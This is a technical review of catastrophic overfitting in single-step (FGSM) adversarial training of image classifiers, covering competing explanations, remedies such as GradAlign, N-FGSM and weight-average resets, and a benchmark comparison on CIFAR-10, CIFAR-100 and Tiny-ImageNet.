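Wong and colleagues thought that random starts prevented catastrophic overfitting by spreading the training examples over the whole ε ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on ten-step PGD examples after moving every pixel of the finished perturbation to −ε or +ε, which put each example at a corner of the ball. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 (out of 255), the network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. A network can therefore become robust without training on any examples from inside the ball, as long as several gradient steps choose the corner.

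They proposed that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. FGSM changes each of the d pixel values by ε, so its perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε√d. With a random start, some pixels stop short of the limit. For a uniform start and a gradient step of size α, with α at most 2ε, they proved that the average length is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At α = 0, only the noise remains and the bound is 0.58ε√d. At α = 2ε, the bound is ε√d, the same as for FGSM. The step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, α = 1.25ε, gives a bound of 0.89ε√d. At ε = 8, this equals the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step size of about 7. The bound is almost exact for inputs with many pixels.

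The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so shortening the perturbation by 11% reduces the error by about a fifth. If the random start works for this reason, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do equally well. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step of 8. The explanation also accounts for the failure at α = 2ε, where the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

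However, a shorter step may only delay the collapse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs instead of 30. Models trained with FGSM steps of 6 and 7 then ended with almost no robustness. The longest step that avoided collapse was 5, which gave 36.4% robustness.

To follow the quality of the linear approximation during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average of

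cos(gradient of the loss at x, gradient of the loss at x + η)

over images x and random points x + η in the ε ball. If the gradient is the same throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In an 18-layer network, alignment was about 0.85 before training and 0.95 shortly before the collapse, and then fell to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it. On ImageNet at ε = 2 and ε = 4, where FGSM training does not collapse, alignment declined gradually.

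Low gradient alignment explains why FGSM stops working, but not why the gradients became misaligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the cause in a network small enough to inspect.

### A collapse caused by one filter

They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at ε = 10. Each filter computes the same weighted sum on every small patch of the image. The results pass through ReLUs, and a final set of weights combines them into the prediction. This network suddenly lost its robustness between epochs 5 and 6, and its gradient alignment fell at the same time. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep network or a large surplus of weights.

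After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbors. Its weights, and the weights applied to its output, kept growing while those of the other three filters stayed much smaller. When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

A short calculation shows why an edge detector can do this. A Laplace filter multiplies the center pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it. On a smooth patch where every pixel is 0.5, it outputs zero, while a filter that averages the same five pixels outputs 0.5. Adding random noise of up to 10/255 to each pixel typically changes the averaging filter's output by 0.01 and the Laplace filter's by 0.10. The Laplace filter's output also starts close to zero, where a ReLU switches on or off.

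In a network with only one filter, the gradient on each patch is a multiple of that filter if its ReLU is on, and zero if it is off. If the patches do not overlap and count equally in the prediction, the gradient alignment between an image and its noisy version is

(patches on in both) / √(patches on in the image × patches on in the noisy version)

If 10 of 1,000 patches are on in the clean image and 500 are on after the noise, the alignment is only 10/√5,000, or 0.14, even if the original 10 all stay on. FGSM uses the slopes of those 10 patches and leaves out the 490 others that turn on a short distance away. In the trained network, the Laplace filter was likewise off on most of the clean image, and noise turned on nearly half of its outputs.

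Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a single-layer network with random weights and enough filters and patches has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. The alignment is close to 1 when ε is small compared with the pixel values. FGSM training therefore starts with high gradient alignment, and later updates reduce it. The demonstration doesn't explain why training favors an edge detector, and the researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

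### Distortion between the clean image and the full step

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, blamed the fixed length of the step. FGSM always produces an example at the maximum perturbation, so training never includes the points along the way, and the decision boundary can bend there. They found that after the collapse, smaller steps in the FGSM direction fooled networks that resisted the full step. The input gradients had also grown, and PGD needed smaller total pixel changes. The one-pixel sine example has the same features, with the loss peaking halfway along the step.

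*SORA* (2026) describes a collapsed network trained at ε = 8 in more detail. Along the FGSM direction, the network's accuracy was high after a step of 6 but much lower after a step of 2. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high after a step of 2 and low after a step of 6. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" and attributes it to perturbations that have a fixed, fairly large size and vary too little. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) describes a related symptom, in which the attack lowers the loss on some training images instead of raising it.

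Whether the distortion causes the collapse depends on which comes first. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined this by resuming an FGSM run one epoch before its collapse and testing it batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

- Until about batch 140, the network was robust, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones.
- From batch 140 to 392, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Accuracy on FGSM images rose to almost the same level whether the attacker took 20%, 60% or 100% of the step.
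- After batch 392, the input gradients grew quickly, and steps of 20% became the most damaging.

In this run, the FGSM direction first became harmless at every length, while other directions became dangerous. The bump along the FGSM line appeared only after the model had lost its robustness. The distortion that Kim and colleagues described is therefore probably a later stage of the collapse, at least in its clearest form. A milder bend could still have come earlier without changing any labels, and *SORA* illustrates one a few batches before the collapse.

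Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found a collapse without that bump. They trained on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary from one gradient and moves the image just past it, so the step length differs from image to image. At ε = 8, accuracy under PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower decline than with FGSM. Afterward, longer steps in the attack direction still did more damage than shorter ones, but the attack's steps had become too short. A linear estimate of the distance divides the network's margin by its slope, so the steeper gradients they measured could have shortened the steps.

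Training on FGSM, which takes a step of fixed length, produced networks whose gradients no longer gave a useful attack direction. When a network was trained on one-step DeepFool, which calculates the step length from the gradient, the calculated length became too small. Overfitting to one value of ε can't explain the DeepFool failure, because the step length isn't fixed. Both failures fit the more general account from 2017, in which training exploits the attack's reliance on a single gradient.

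### Tests of length, range and variety

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then tested the earlier explanations separately. To test length, they computed random-start perturbations with different gradient steps and stretched each one to the length of an FGSM perturbation. If length alone caused the collapse, every version should have failed. The robust accuracies at the end of training were:

| Gradient step before stretching | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
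|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 34.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.5ε | 36.4% | 19.0% |
| 0.75ε | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ε | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Long perturbations risked causing the collapse when they closely followed the gradient's signs, but not when they pointed mostly in the random starting direction. However, training with mostly random perturbations also improved robustness less. At ε = 8, the best robust accuracy during training was 34.1% with the smallest gradient step and 43.8% with a step of 0.75ε.

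In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) found that, with small perturbations, the collapse occurs mainly under an ℓ∞ limit and much less under a limit on Euclidean length. They relate this to how concentrated the gradient is. If a few pixels have nearly all the slope, a Euclidean step mostly changes those pixels, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, including those with slopes near zero, whose signs carry little information.

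Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested whether training needs to cover the whole range of pixel changes by starting every pixel at either −ε or +ε. After a gradient step of ε, a pixel's total change can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues had blamed the restriction to these three values for the failure of the 2017 recipe on MNIST. Training with the new start nevertheless reached 80.6% robust accuracy on MNIST, compared with 31.8% for the 2017 recipe and 86.1% for a uniform start. Covering the full range may help a little, but it is not essential.

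To test the effect of variety, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli separated two uses of the random start. Wong and colleagues computed the gradient at x + η and added the step to the same η. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed the gradient at a different random point but still added the step to η. They measured variety by how much two attacks on the same image differed. As they moved the two points apart, variety stayed almost the same, but the collapse came earlier. A gradient is evidently most useful when computed near the point where the attacker applies it, and random variation doesn't make up for computing it elsewhere.

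They concluded that none of these factors alone explained the collapse. All of these factors concern the attack, so it was still possible that the data played a part.

### Planting fragile features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse on purpose. They added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image that depended only on its class:

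new image = x + β·v(y)

Each class y had its own pattern v(y), made of smooth waves that the researchers reduced to −1 and +1, so the constant β set how much the pattern changed each pixel. The patterns identify the class perfectly and are easy to learn, but an attacker can weaken them. At β = 8, an attacker with ε = 6 can reduce the pattern's strength to 2, which the picture's own content can easily hide.

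They trained networks with FGSM at several values of β and ε. At ε = 4 and ε = 6, FGSM training on the original images does not collapse, but with the patterns added, robust accuracy fell to zero when β was similar to ε. When β was much smaller than ε, the networks did not use the patterns and stayed about as robust as before. When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. At ε = 2 no value of β caused a collapse. At ε = 8 training collapsed for most values of β, and also on the original images.

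The researchers also tested which information a network relied on, using images with the right patterns, the original images, and images with patterns from the wrong classes. At β = 8 and ε = 6, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy was almost perfect with the right patterns, no better than chance without them, and close to zero with the wrong ones, so it relied on the patterns alone. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the content of the images. The FGSM-trained network did the same until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinarily trained network.

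Combining the two kinds of information seems to require curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply at first in both FGSM and PGD training. In PGD training it then leveled off, because the attack can follow a curved loss and so training penalizes further curvature. In FGSM training it jumped at the collapse and ended 100 times higher. The curves had the same shape on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

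As a control, they removed from each picture everything that overlapped with the patterns before adding them. A network could then ignore either the pictures or the patterns, without having to combine them. Curvature stayed low, and the settings that had caused a collapse no longer did. This is the best evidence in the study, because the patterns were as predictive as before and only their interaction with the pictures had changed.

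Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the collapse happens when the network takes a shortcut. To become robust, the network has to combine easy, fragile features with harder ones, which makes the loss more curved. Eventually the loss is so curved that FGSM no longer produces effective attacks, and the network can go back to the easy features and drop the others. In support of this last step, they found that a simple classifier using the network's internal features became worse at recognizing the original pictures after the collapse.

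They also caused the collapse on four other image datasets, in a wider network and with Euclidean perturbations. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed that the network was not robust, so the curvature that makes single-step attacks fail can evidently make multi-step attacks fail too.

The explanation is weakest when extended from planted features to natural ones, because nobody has identified the features in ordinary photographs that cause the collapse. Fine detail is one candidate. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered it out of CIFAR-10, FGSM training at ε = 8 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of zero. This is consistent with the edge detector in the single-layer network, which responds to fine detail. But fine detail can't be the whole cause, because robust accuracy on the filtered data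 was again zero at ε = 16, and random planted patterns can also cause a collapse.

### Comparing a collapsed network with a backdoored one

In self-fitting, a collapsed network uses the label information contained in the FGSM perturbation itself. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* also reported that some of the network's channels come to specialize in this information. In April 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the collapsed network to a backdoored one in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A backdoored network behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives the answer an attacker has chosen. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger and the correct label is the chosen answer.

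Zhao and colleagues consider unlearnable data an even closer match. In such data, every training image has an added perturbation but keeps its correct label, so that a network learns the perturbations instead of the pictures. Strong perturbations leave the network almost useless on clean images, but weak ones hardly affect it. Because collapsed networks still classify clean images fairly well, they describe catastrophic overfitting as a version of this effect with a weak trigger.

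To look for the trigger, researchers kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a penalty for perturbations that resembled their class average. Without the penalty, random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16 ended with 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and zero under PGD. With the penalty, the network did not collapse and had 21.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. The penalty worked with two training methods, two networks and two datasets.

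Other measurements fit the analogy less well. Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. Afterward the groups overlapped completely, although a trigger that reveals the label should separate them. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. The penalty's success shows that patterns shared by a class matter, but the penalty could also stabilize training for other reasons.

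If a collapsed network resembles a backdoored one, treatments for backdoors should help. One epoch of training on clean images brought networks out of the collapsed state. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return, although several variants of the treatment kept training stable in all three of their runs. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights that are unusually large relative to their layer's average, and that penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. They suspect the outliers form a separate pathway for the perturbation.

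### When small weight changes redirect the attack

As Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out, the weights also determine which altered image the attack produces. The mixed Hessian measures this influence. It is the matrix of derivatives

∂²loss / (∂weight ∂pixel)

Each entry of the mixed Hessian gives the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel changes as one weight changes. The ordinary input Hessian instead describes how that slope changes as the attacker perturbs the image. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the input gradient changes by approximately the mixed Hessian multiplied by Δθ.

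Suppose the loss has a slope of +0.02 at some pixel, so FGSM brightens it. A training update then lowers one weight by 0.01. If the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel and weight is 0.5, the slope falls to 0.015 and FGSM still brightens the pixel. If the derivative is 5, the slope becomes −0.03 and FGSM darkens the pixel instead. When a single update flips the sign at many pixels, it moves the attack to a different corner of the ε ball, and what the network learned at the previous corner may no longer apply.

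*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (ICML 2026) attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. It reports that a regularizer designed to stabilize training by limiting this growth prevents the collapse and also improves multi-step training. An advantage of this explanation is that it covers the interaction between the weights and the attack, whereas gradient alignment and input curvature describe a network with fixed weights. It doesn't yet explain what starts the growth, and the regularizer's success can't settle that, because quite different regularizers also prevent the collapse.

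### Saving the weights during the collapse

Most earlier studies tested a network only once per epoch, too rarely to see how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8 and saved the weights every 100 batches, and every 25 in a further run. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs, and the steep fall took about 75 batches.

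Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the network changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pan also saved a moving average of the weights, in which each new version counted for 0.05%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the event. This required recalculating the batch normalization statistics for the averaged weights, which otherwise perform no better than chance.

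Having a robust and a collapsed set of weights from the same moment allowed a further experiment. Pan moved in a straight line from the average w̄ to the current weights w,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α going from 0 to 1

and attacked the network afresh at each point. The experiment covered 12 pairs of checkpoints, half from before the collapse and half from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly after α had passed 0.6. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the robust one.

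Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent does little to correct them. This would explain why a network rarely recovers by itself. It also contradicts the assumption that the network collapses because collapsing greatly lowers its training loss.

The 7.5% change in loss is weaker evidence of flatness than it seems, however, because Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to only about 0.6. A network that matches this target perfectly still has a loss of about 1.5, while guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of the range between these two values. The loss is flat along this direction compared with the sharp drop in robustness, but it may still have a slope.

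The evidence that the drift is random is weaker. Pan argues that the averaged network stays robust because averaging cancels random drift, but averaging cancels only fluctuations around a fixed point, and if the weights drift freely, their average drifts too. A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind, because after 100 batches the new weights make up only about 5% of it. Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. The checkpoints come from this kind of training, so they don't show an unbiased random walk.

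Pan also tracked 1,000 validation images individually. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had classified these images by a narrower margin from the beginning, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others. In a second run with different random numbers, the images became vulnerable in a similar order. The collapse therefore spreads from images near the decision boundary, even though average accuracy seems to fall all at once.

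### Agreement and conflict between the explanations

Several of these explanations describe the same event with different measurements. *SORA* proves that for small steps, the loss of alignment between the gradients before and after an attack step depends on the input Hessian and grows with the part of the gradient's change that is perpendicular to the gradient. Falling gradient alignment and rising curvature are thus closely related measurements of a failing linear approximation. The bump along the FGSM line is a visible result of this failure. The comparison with backdoors concerns how the network classifies FGSM images after the failure.

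Of the proposed explanations, the idea that the training examples vary too little conflicts most clearly with the evidence. Multi-step training works even when every perturbation is at a corner of the allowed region, three possible values per pixel can be enough, and training runs with equally varied perturbations can collapse at different times. Variety may still help a single-step attack, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent collapse.

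Perturbation length is a better-supported explanation, since shorter steps reliably allow training at a larger ε or for longer without collapse. But Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli avoided the collapse with stretched perturbations, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point to a later single-step method that avoids it with perturbations longer than FGSM's. Length matters because a long step along the gradient's signs relies on the linear approximation over a greater distance, while a long perturbation made mostly of noise relies on it less.

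The explanations differ more deeply on whether the network gains anything by collapsing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say that it does, because it can return to features that are easier to learn. In Pan's account, the weights drift without any such gain. The experiments with planted patterns favor the first view, since changing only how the patterns overlapped with the pictures decided whether networks collapsed, and aimless drift would not obviously depend on that overlap. The 7-point rise in clean accuracy also suggests a gain. The two accounts could both be right if the weights first cross a nearly flat region and the network gains only once FGSM has stopped working. Pan's later checkpoints, where accuracy under a three-step attack rises to 86%, are consistent with this order, but no experiment has combined planted features with closely spaced checkpoints.

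Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. One filter was responsible in the four-filter network, and Zhao and colleagues blame outlying weights. In Pan's deep network, restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the healthy checkpoint's 40.9%. The damage was spread over features that the whole network shares. Penalizing outliers could still prevent a collapse, even if resetting a few weights can't undo one.

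### Which measurements give a warning

Some of the explanations predict the conditions for a collapse. The one based on perturbation length predicts that a larger ε or a longer gradient step makes collapse more likely, and the one based on planted features predicts a risk of collapse when the features' strength is close to ε. Neither predicts the epoch when collapse will occur, so researchers have to monitor the gradients during training to find it.

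Pan found that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the steep fall in robustness. Over the last 3,000 batches before the fall, the variance of this cosine grew at least 150-fold and successive values became more alike, a pattern also seen in other systems close to a sudden transition. Measuring the cosine requires a multi-step attack, which uses some of the time that single-step training saves.

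*SORA* compares the gradient that produces the adversarial example with the gradient at that example. This signal needs almost no extra computation, because training already computes the second gradient when it updates the weights. In one FGSM run, the signal and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The share of images whose loss falls under attack changed later.

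Tests made once per epoch are too slow to warn of a collapse reliably. Pan computed statistical warning signs from the epoch records of 11 runs that collapsed, and the signs appeared in only three. A gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is not a reliable sign either, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs. Even the cosine can miss a failure. In a run with another single-step method, it stayed at 0.85 on the validation images while accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

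No measurement at the start of training predicts when a particular run will collapse, and the outcome may depend on small random differences. Adding the extra tests changed the sequence of random numbers, and Pan found that this alone changed which runs collapsed.

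## Ways to prevent the collapse and how well they work, since 2020

Early stopping avoids the collapse but lowers accuracy, so researchers have looked for ways to finish training without a collapse. Their methods penalize curvature in the loss, change the perturbation, single out suspicious training examples or repair the weights.

### Penalizing a curved loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how well one gradient describes the ε ball. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor alignment to the training loss:

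loss(θ, x + δ, y) + λ·[1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, η is a random perturbation within the ε ball, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the one-pixel example from 2017, where the loss is 1 + sin(πδ/ε), FGSM steps over the bump and misses it. But the slope is negative at every point more than ε/2 from the clean image, so the term in brackets is 2 for half of all random points.

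Reducing this penalty requires calculating how each weight affects the input gradients, which means backpropagating through a gradient calculation. *SORA* lists three forward and two backward passes per update for GradAlign, compared with two of each for FGSM, but this count understates the difference in training time. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained 21 methods under the same conditions and timed them. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 94 minutes and plain FGSM took 33. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, GradAlign took ten hours, two more than multi-step training. GradAlign did improve robustness, with 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM.

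ELLE, published in 2024, penalizes curvature using only values of the loss. It picks two random points a and b in the ε ball and a third point c at a fraction t of the way from a to b, and adds

λ·[loss(c) − (1 − t)·loss(a) − t·loss(b)]²

This is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. In the one-pixel example, a is the clean image, b is the end of the FGSM step and c is halfway between them. The losses at a, b and c are 1, 1 and 2, so the squared error is 1.

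ELLE took 49 minutes on CIFAR-10, about half as long as GradAlign, but was unreliable. Its AutoAttack accuracy over three runs averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is about what two runs at 47% and one at 3% would produce. *SORA* reports that on wide networks the penalty could become so large that the calculation overflowed, a numerical failure rather than catastrophic overfitting.

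### More noise and no clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), changes only how training constructs the perturbation:

1. Add noise η to the image, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between −2ε and +2ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + η.
3. Move every pixel by a further ε according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Train on the result without clipping it to the ε ball.

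Each update takes two gradients, as in FGSM training. At ε = 8 (out of 255), training can change a pixel by up to 24, although attackers at test time can change it by at most 8.

This seems to contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The noise contributes an average squared change of (2ε)²/3 = 4ε²/3 per pixel. If the signs of the gradient are roughly independent of the noise, the step adds ε², so the length is about

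√(4ε²/3 + ε²) · √d ≈ 1.53ε√d

This is about half as long again as the FGSM perturbation, so a perturbation doesn't have to be short to prevent a collapse.

A parameter search in *SORA* suggests how to reconcile the two results. It used PathMNIST, a set of small color pictures of colorectal tissue in nine classes, on which single-step methods collapse easily. These are the accuracies under ten-step PGD at ε = 8:

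| Noise range per pixel | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε | ε | 0.8% |
| ±2ε | ε | 18.8% |
| ±3ε | ε | 20.6% |
| ±2ε | 2ε | 1.2% |
| ±2ε | 0.75ε | 27.6% |
| ±2ε | 0.5ε | 37.1% |

More noise helped prevent the collapse even though it lengthened the perturbation, and a shorter gradient step helped when the noise was held fixed. The length of the step along the gradient's signs therefore seems to matter more than the perturbation's total length, as in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiment with stretched perturbations. But a shorter step also weakens the training attack. Halving the step on CIFAR-10, where N-FGSM had not collapsed, reduced robust accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

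Large noise also reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scored 79.05% on clean images and 43.95% under AutoAttack, while FGSM with an ordinary random start scored 82.61% and 42.48%.

### Moving fewer pixels by the full step

FGSM changes a pixel by the full ε even when its gradient is almost zero. ZeroGrad, from 2021, sets the smallest gradient entries of each image to zero before taking the signs, so the gradient step does not change those pixels. It needs no extra gradient computations. Its accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 45.94% in the benchmark, but in the *SORA* comparison it fell to zero on a wide residual network.

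Mehouachi and Jabari make the change gradual. Their attack limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation, where p = 2 gives Euclidean length and very large p approaches the ℓ∞ limit. For a linear loss, the strongest perturbation under an ℓp limit moves each pixel in proportion to

|gradient at the pixel|^(1/(p − 1))

If one pixel's gradient is a hundredth of another's, the first pixel changes a hundredth as much as the second with p = 2, a tenth as much with p = 3, and equally under FGSM. The method adjusts p during training according to how concentrated the gradient is, which it measures with entropy and the participation ratio, a quantity from physics that estimates how many pixels account for most of the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari report that this prevents the collapse without noise or an additional penalty. Neither of the two large comparisons from 2026 includes the method, so it is hard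 to rank against the others.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

The method that *SORA* introduces adapts the length of the step. Let s be the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction at the start and s′ the slope after a step of length α. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at

α* = α / (1 − s′/s)

If 80% of the slope remains after the step, the peak is at five times that distance. If s′ is at least s, there is no peak ahead and the method takes the longest step it allows. In the one-pixel example, the slope at the end of the FGSM step is the negative of the slope at the start, so the ratio is −1 and the formula gives ε/2, where the bump that FGSM misses has its top.

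Training already computes both gradients, but the second comes too late to use on the current batch, so the method keeps a running average of s′/s and uses it for the next batch. In practice, it replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and limits α* to 2ε. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate step size between 0 and α*. At ε = 8, the limit applies until the average ratio falls below about 0.68.

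On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at the limit after a few early batches, so adapting it had almost no effect. The method scored 43.83% under AutoAttack, almost the same as N-FGSM, with slightly higher accuracy on clean images. On PathMNIST, the step kept changing, and the method scored 35.54%, while N-FGSM with its usual settings scored 1.90%. Removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

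*SORA*'s results don't support its claim that its method is the only fast one that is best or tied for best in every setting. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images, did better on CIFAR-10, scoring 45.90% under AutoAttack. The researchers also calibrated two of their own method's three hyperparameters on PathMNIST, which may account for part of its lead there.

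### Abnormal training examples

Lin and colleagues call a training example abnormal if the attack lowers its loss instead of raising it. With a random start η and a gradient step δ, the condition is

loss(θ, x + η + δ, y) < loss(θ, x + η, y)

The regularizer penalizes the number of abnormal examples in a batch and how much the attack step changes the network's confidence and raw outputs on them. Training already computes these quantities, so each update still takes two gradient computations.

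The penalty acts only when abnormal examples appear, and it usually runs on top of another method that may already prevent them. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, N-FGSM scored 48.15% with or without the penalty, so the penalty probably never took effect. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, adding it to N-FGSM lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 47.77% to 47.38%. On PathMNIST, where N-FGSM did collapse, the penalty failed to prevent it, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.89%. The clearest gain was on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the score rose from 15.52% to 17.18%, but that compares one run of each method.

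### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan had found that a running average of the weights could stay robust while the current weights collapsed. The remedy puts the average back into the network:

1. After every batch, update the average: w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w.
2. After every epoch, measure the accuracy of w under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images, which are images kept out of training.
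3. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, replace w with w̄ and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while at the start of a collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. Pan repeated one run from the same starting point with thresholds of 8 and 10 points. With the 8-point threshold, the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the 10-point threshold, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the network finished with 7.94%.

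Pan says the reset adds no computation because the benchmark already measures PGD accuracy every epoch. For a developer who doesn't already measure it, running ten PGD steps on 1,000 images adds about 10% to the number of gradients computed in an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10.

The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training. The network finished with 38.34% accuracy, about the same as the 37.28% it reaches in the benchmark without resets. In these runs the average drifted along with the weights, so there was no robust network to return to. Pan therefore combined the reset with a different training loss:

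cross-entropy(z, y) + (γ/B)·‖Z − Z′‖* + m·‖z − z′‖²

Here z and z′ are the network's raw outputs for the clean and the adversarial image, and Z and Z′ collect them for a batch of B images. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Both penalties push the network to give similar outputs on clean and adversarial images. Each update needs three forward passes, and a training run takes about one hour, compared with about two hours for multi-step training.

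Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed. With resets, all four ended well, averaging 50.45% under AutoAttack. However, a reset fired in only one of the four, which weakens the evidence that resets help. Another run that had collapsed without resets did not collapse this time, even though no reset fired, so small random differences must have made the difference. Better evidence comes from repeating the run with two thresholds, and from a control in which a reset at a fixed epoch restored the same run to 49.99%. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

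### A comparison on equal terms

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, training lengths and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of multi-step training in one codebase. They used each method to train an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs at ε = 8, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule and no outside data. They smoothed the training labels, averaged the weights and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. Each result is the mean of three runs.

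Pan later followed the same protocol, usually with four runs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on three datasets and training time on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% | 32 |
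| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| N-FGSM with abnormal-example penalty | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% | 31 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| Multi-step training, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

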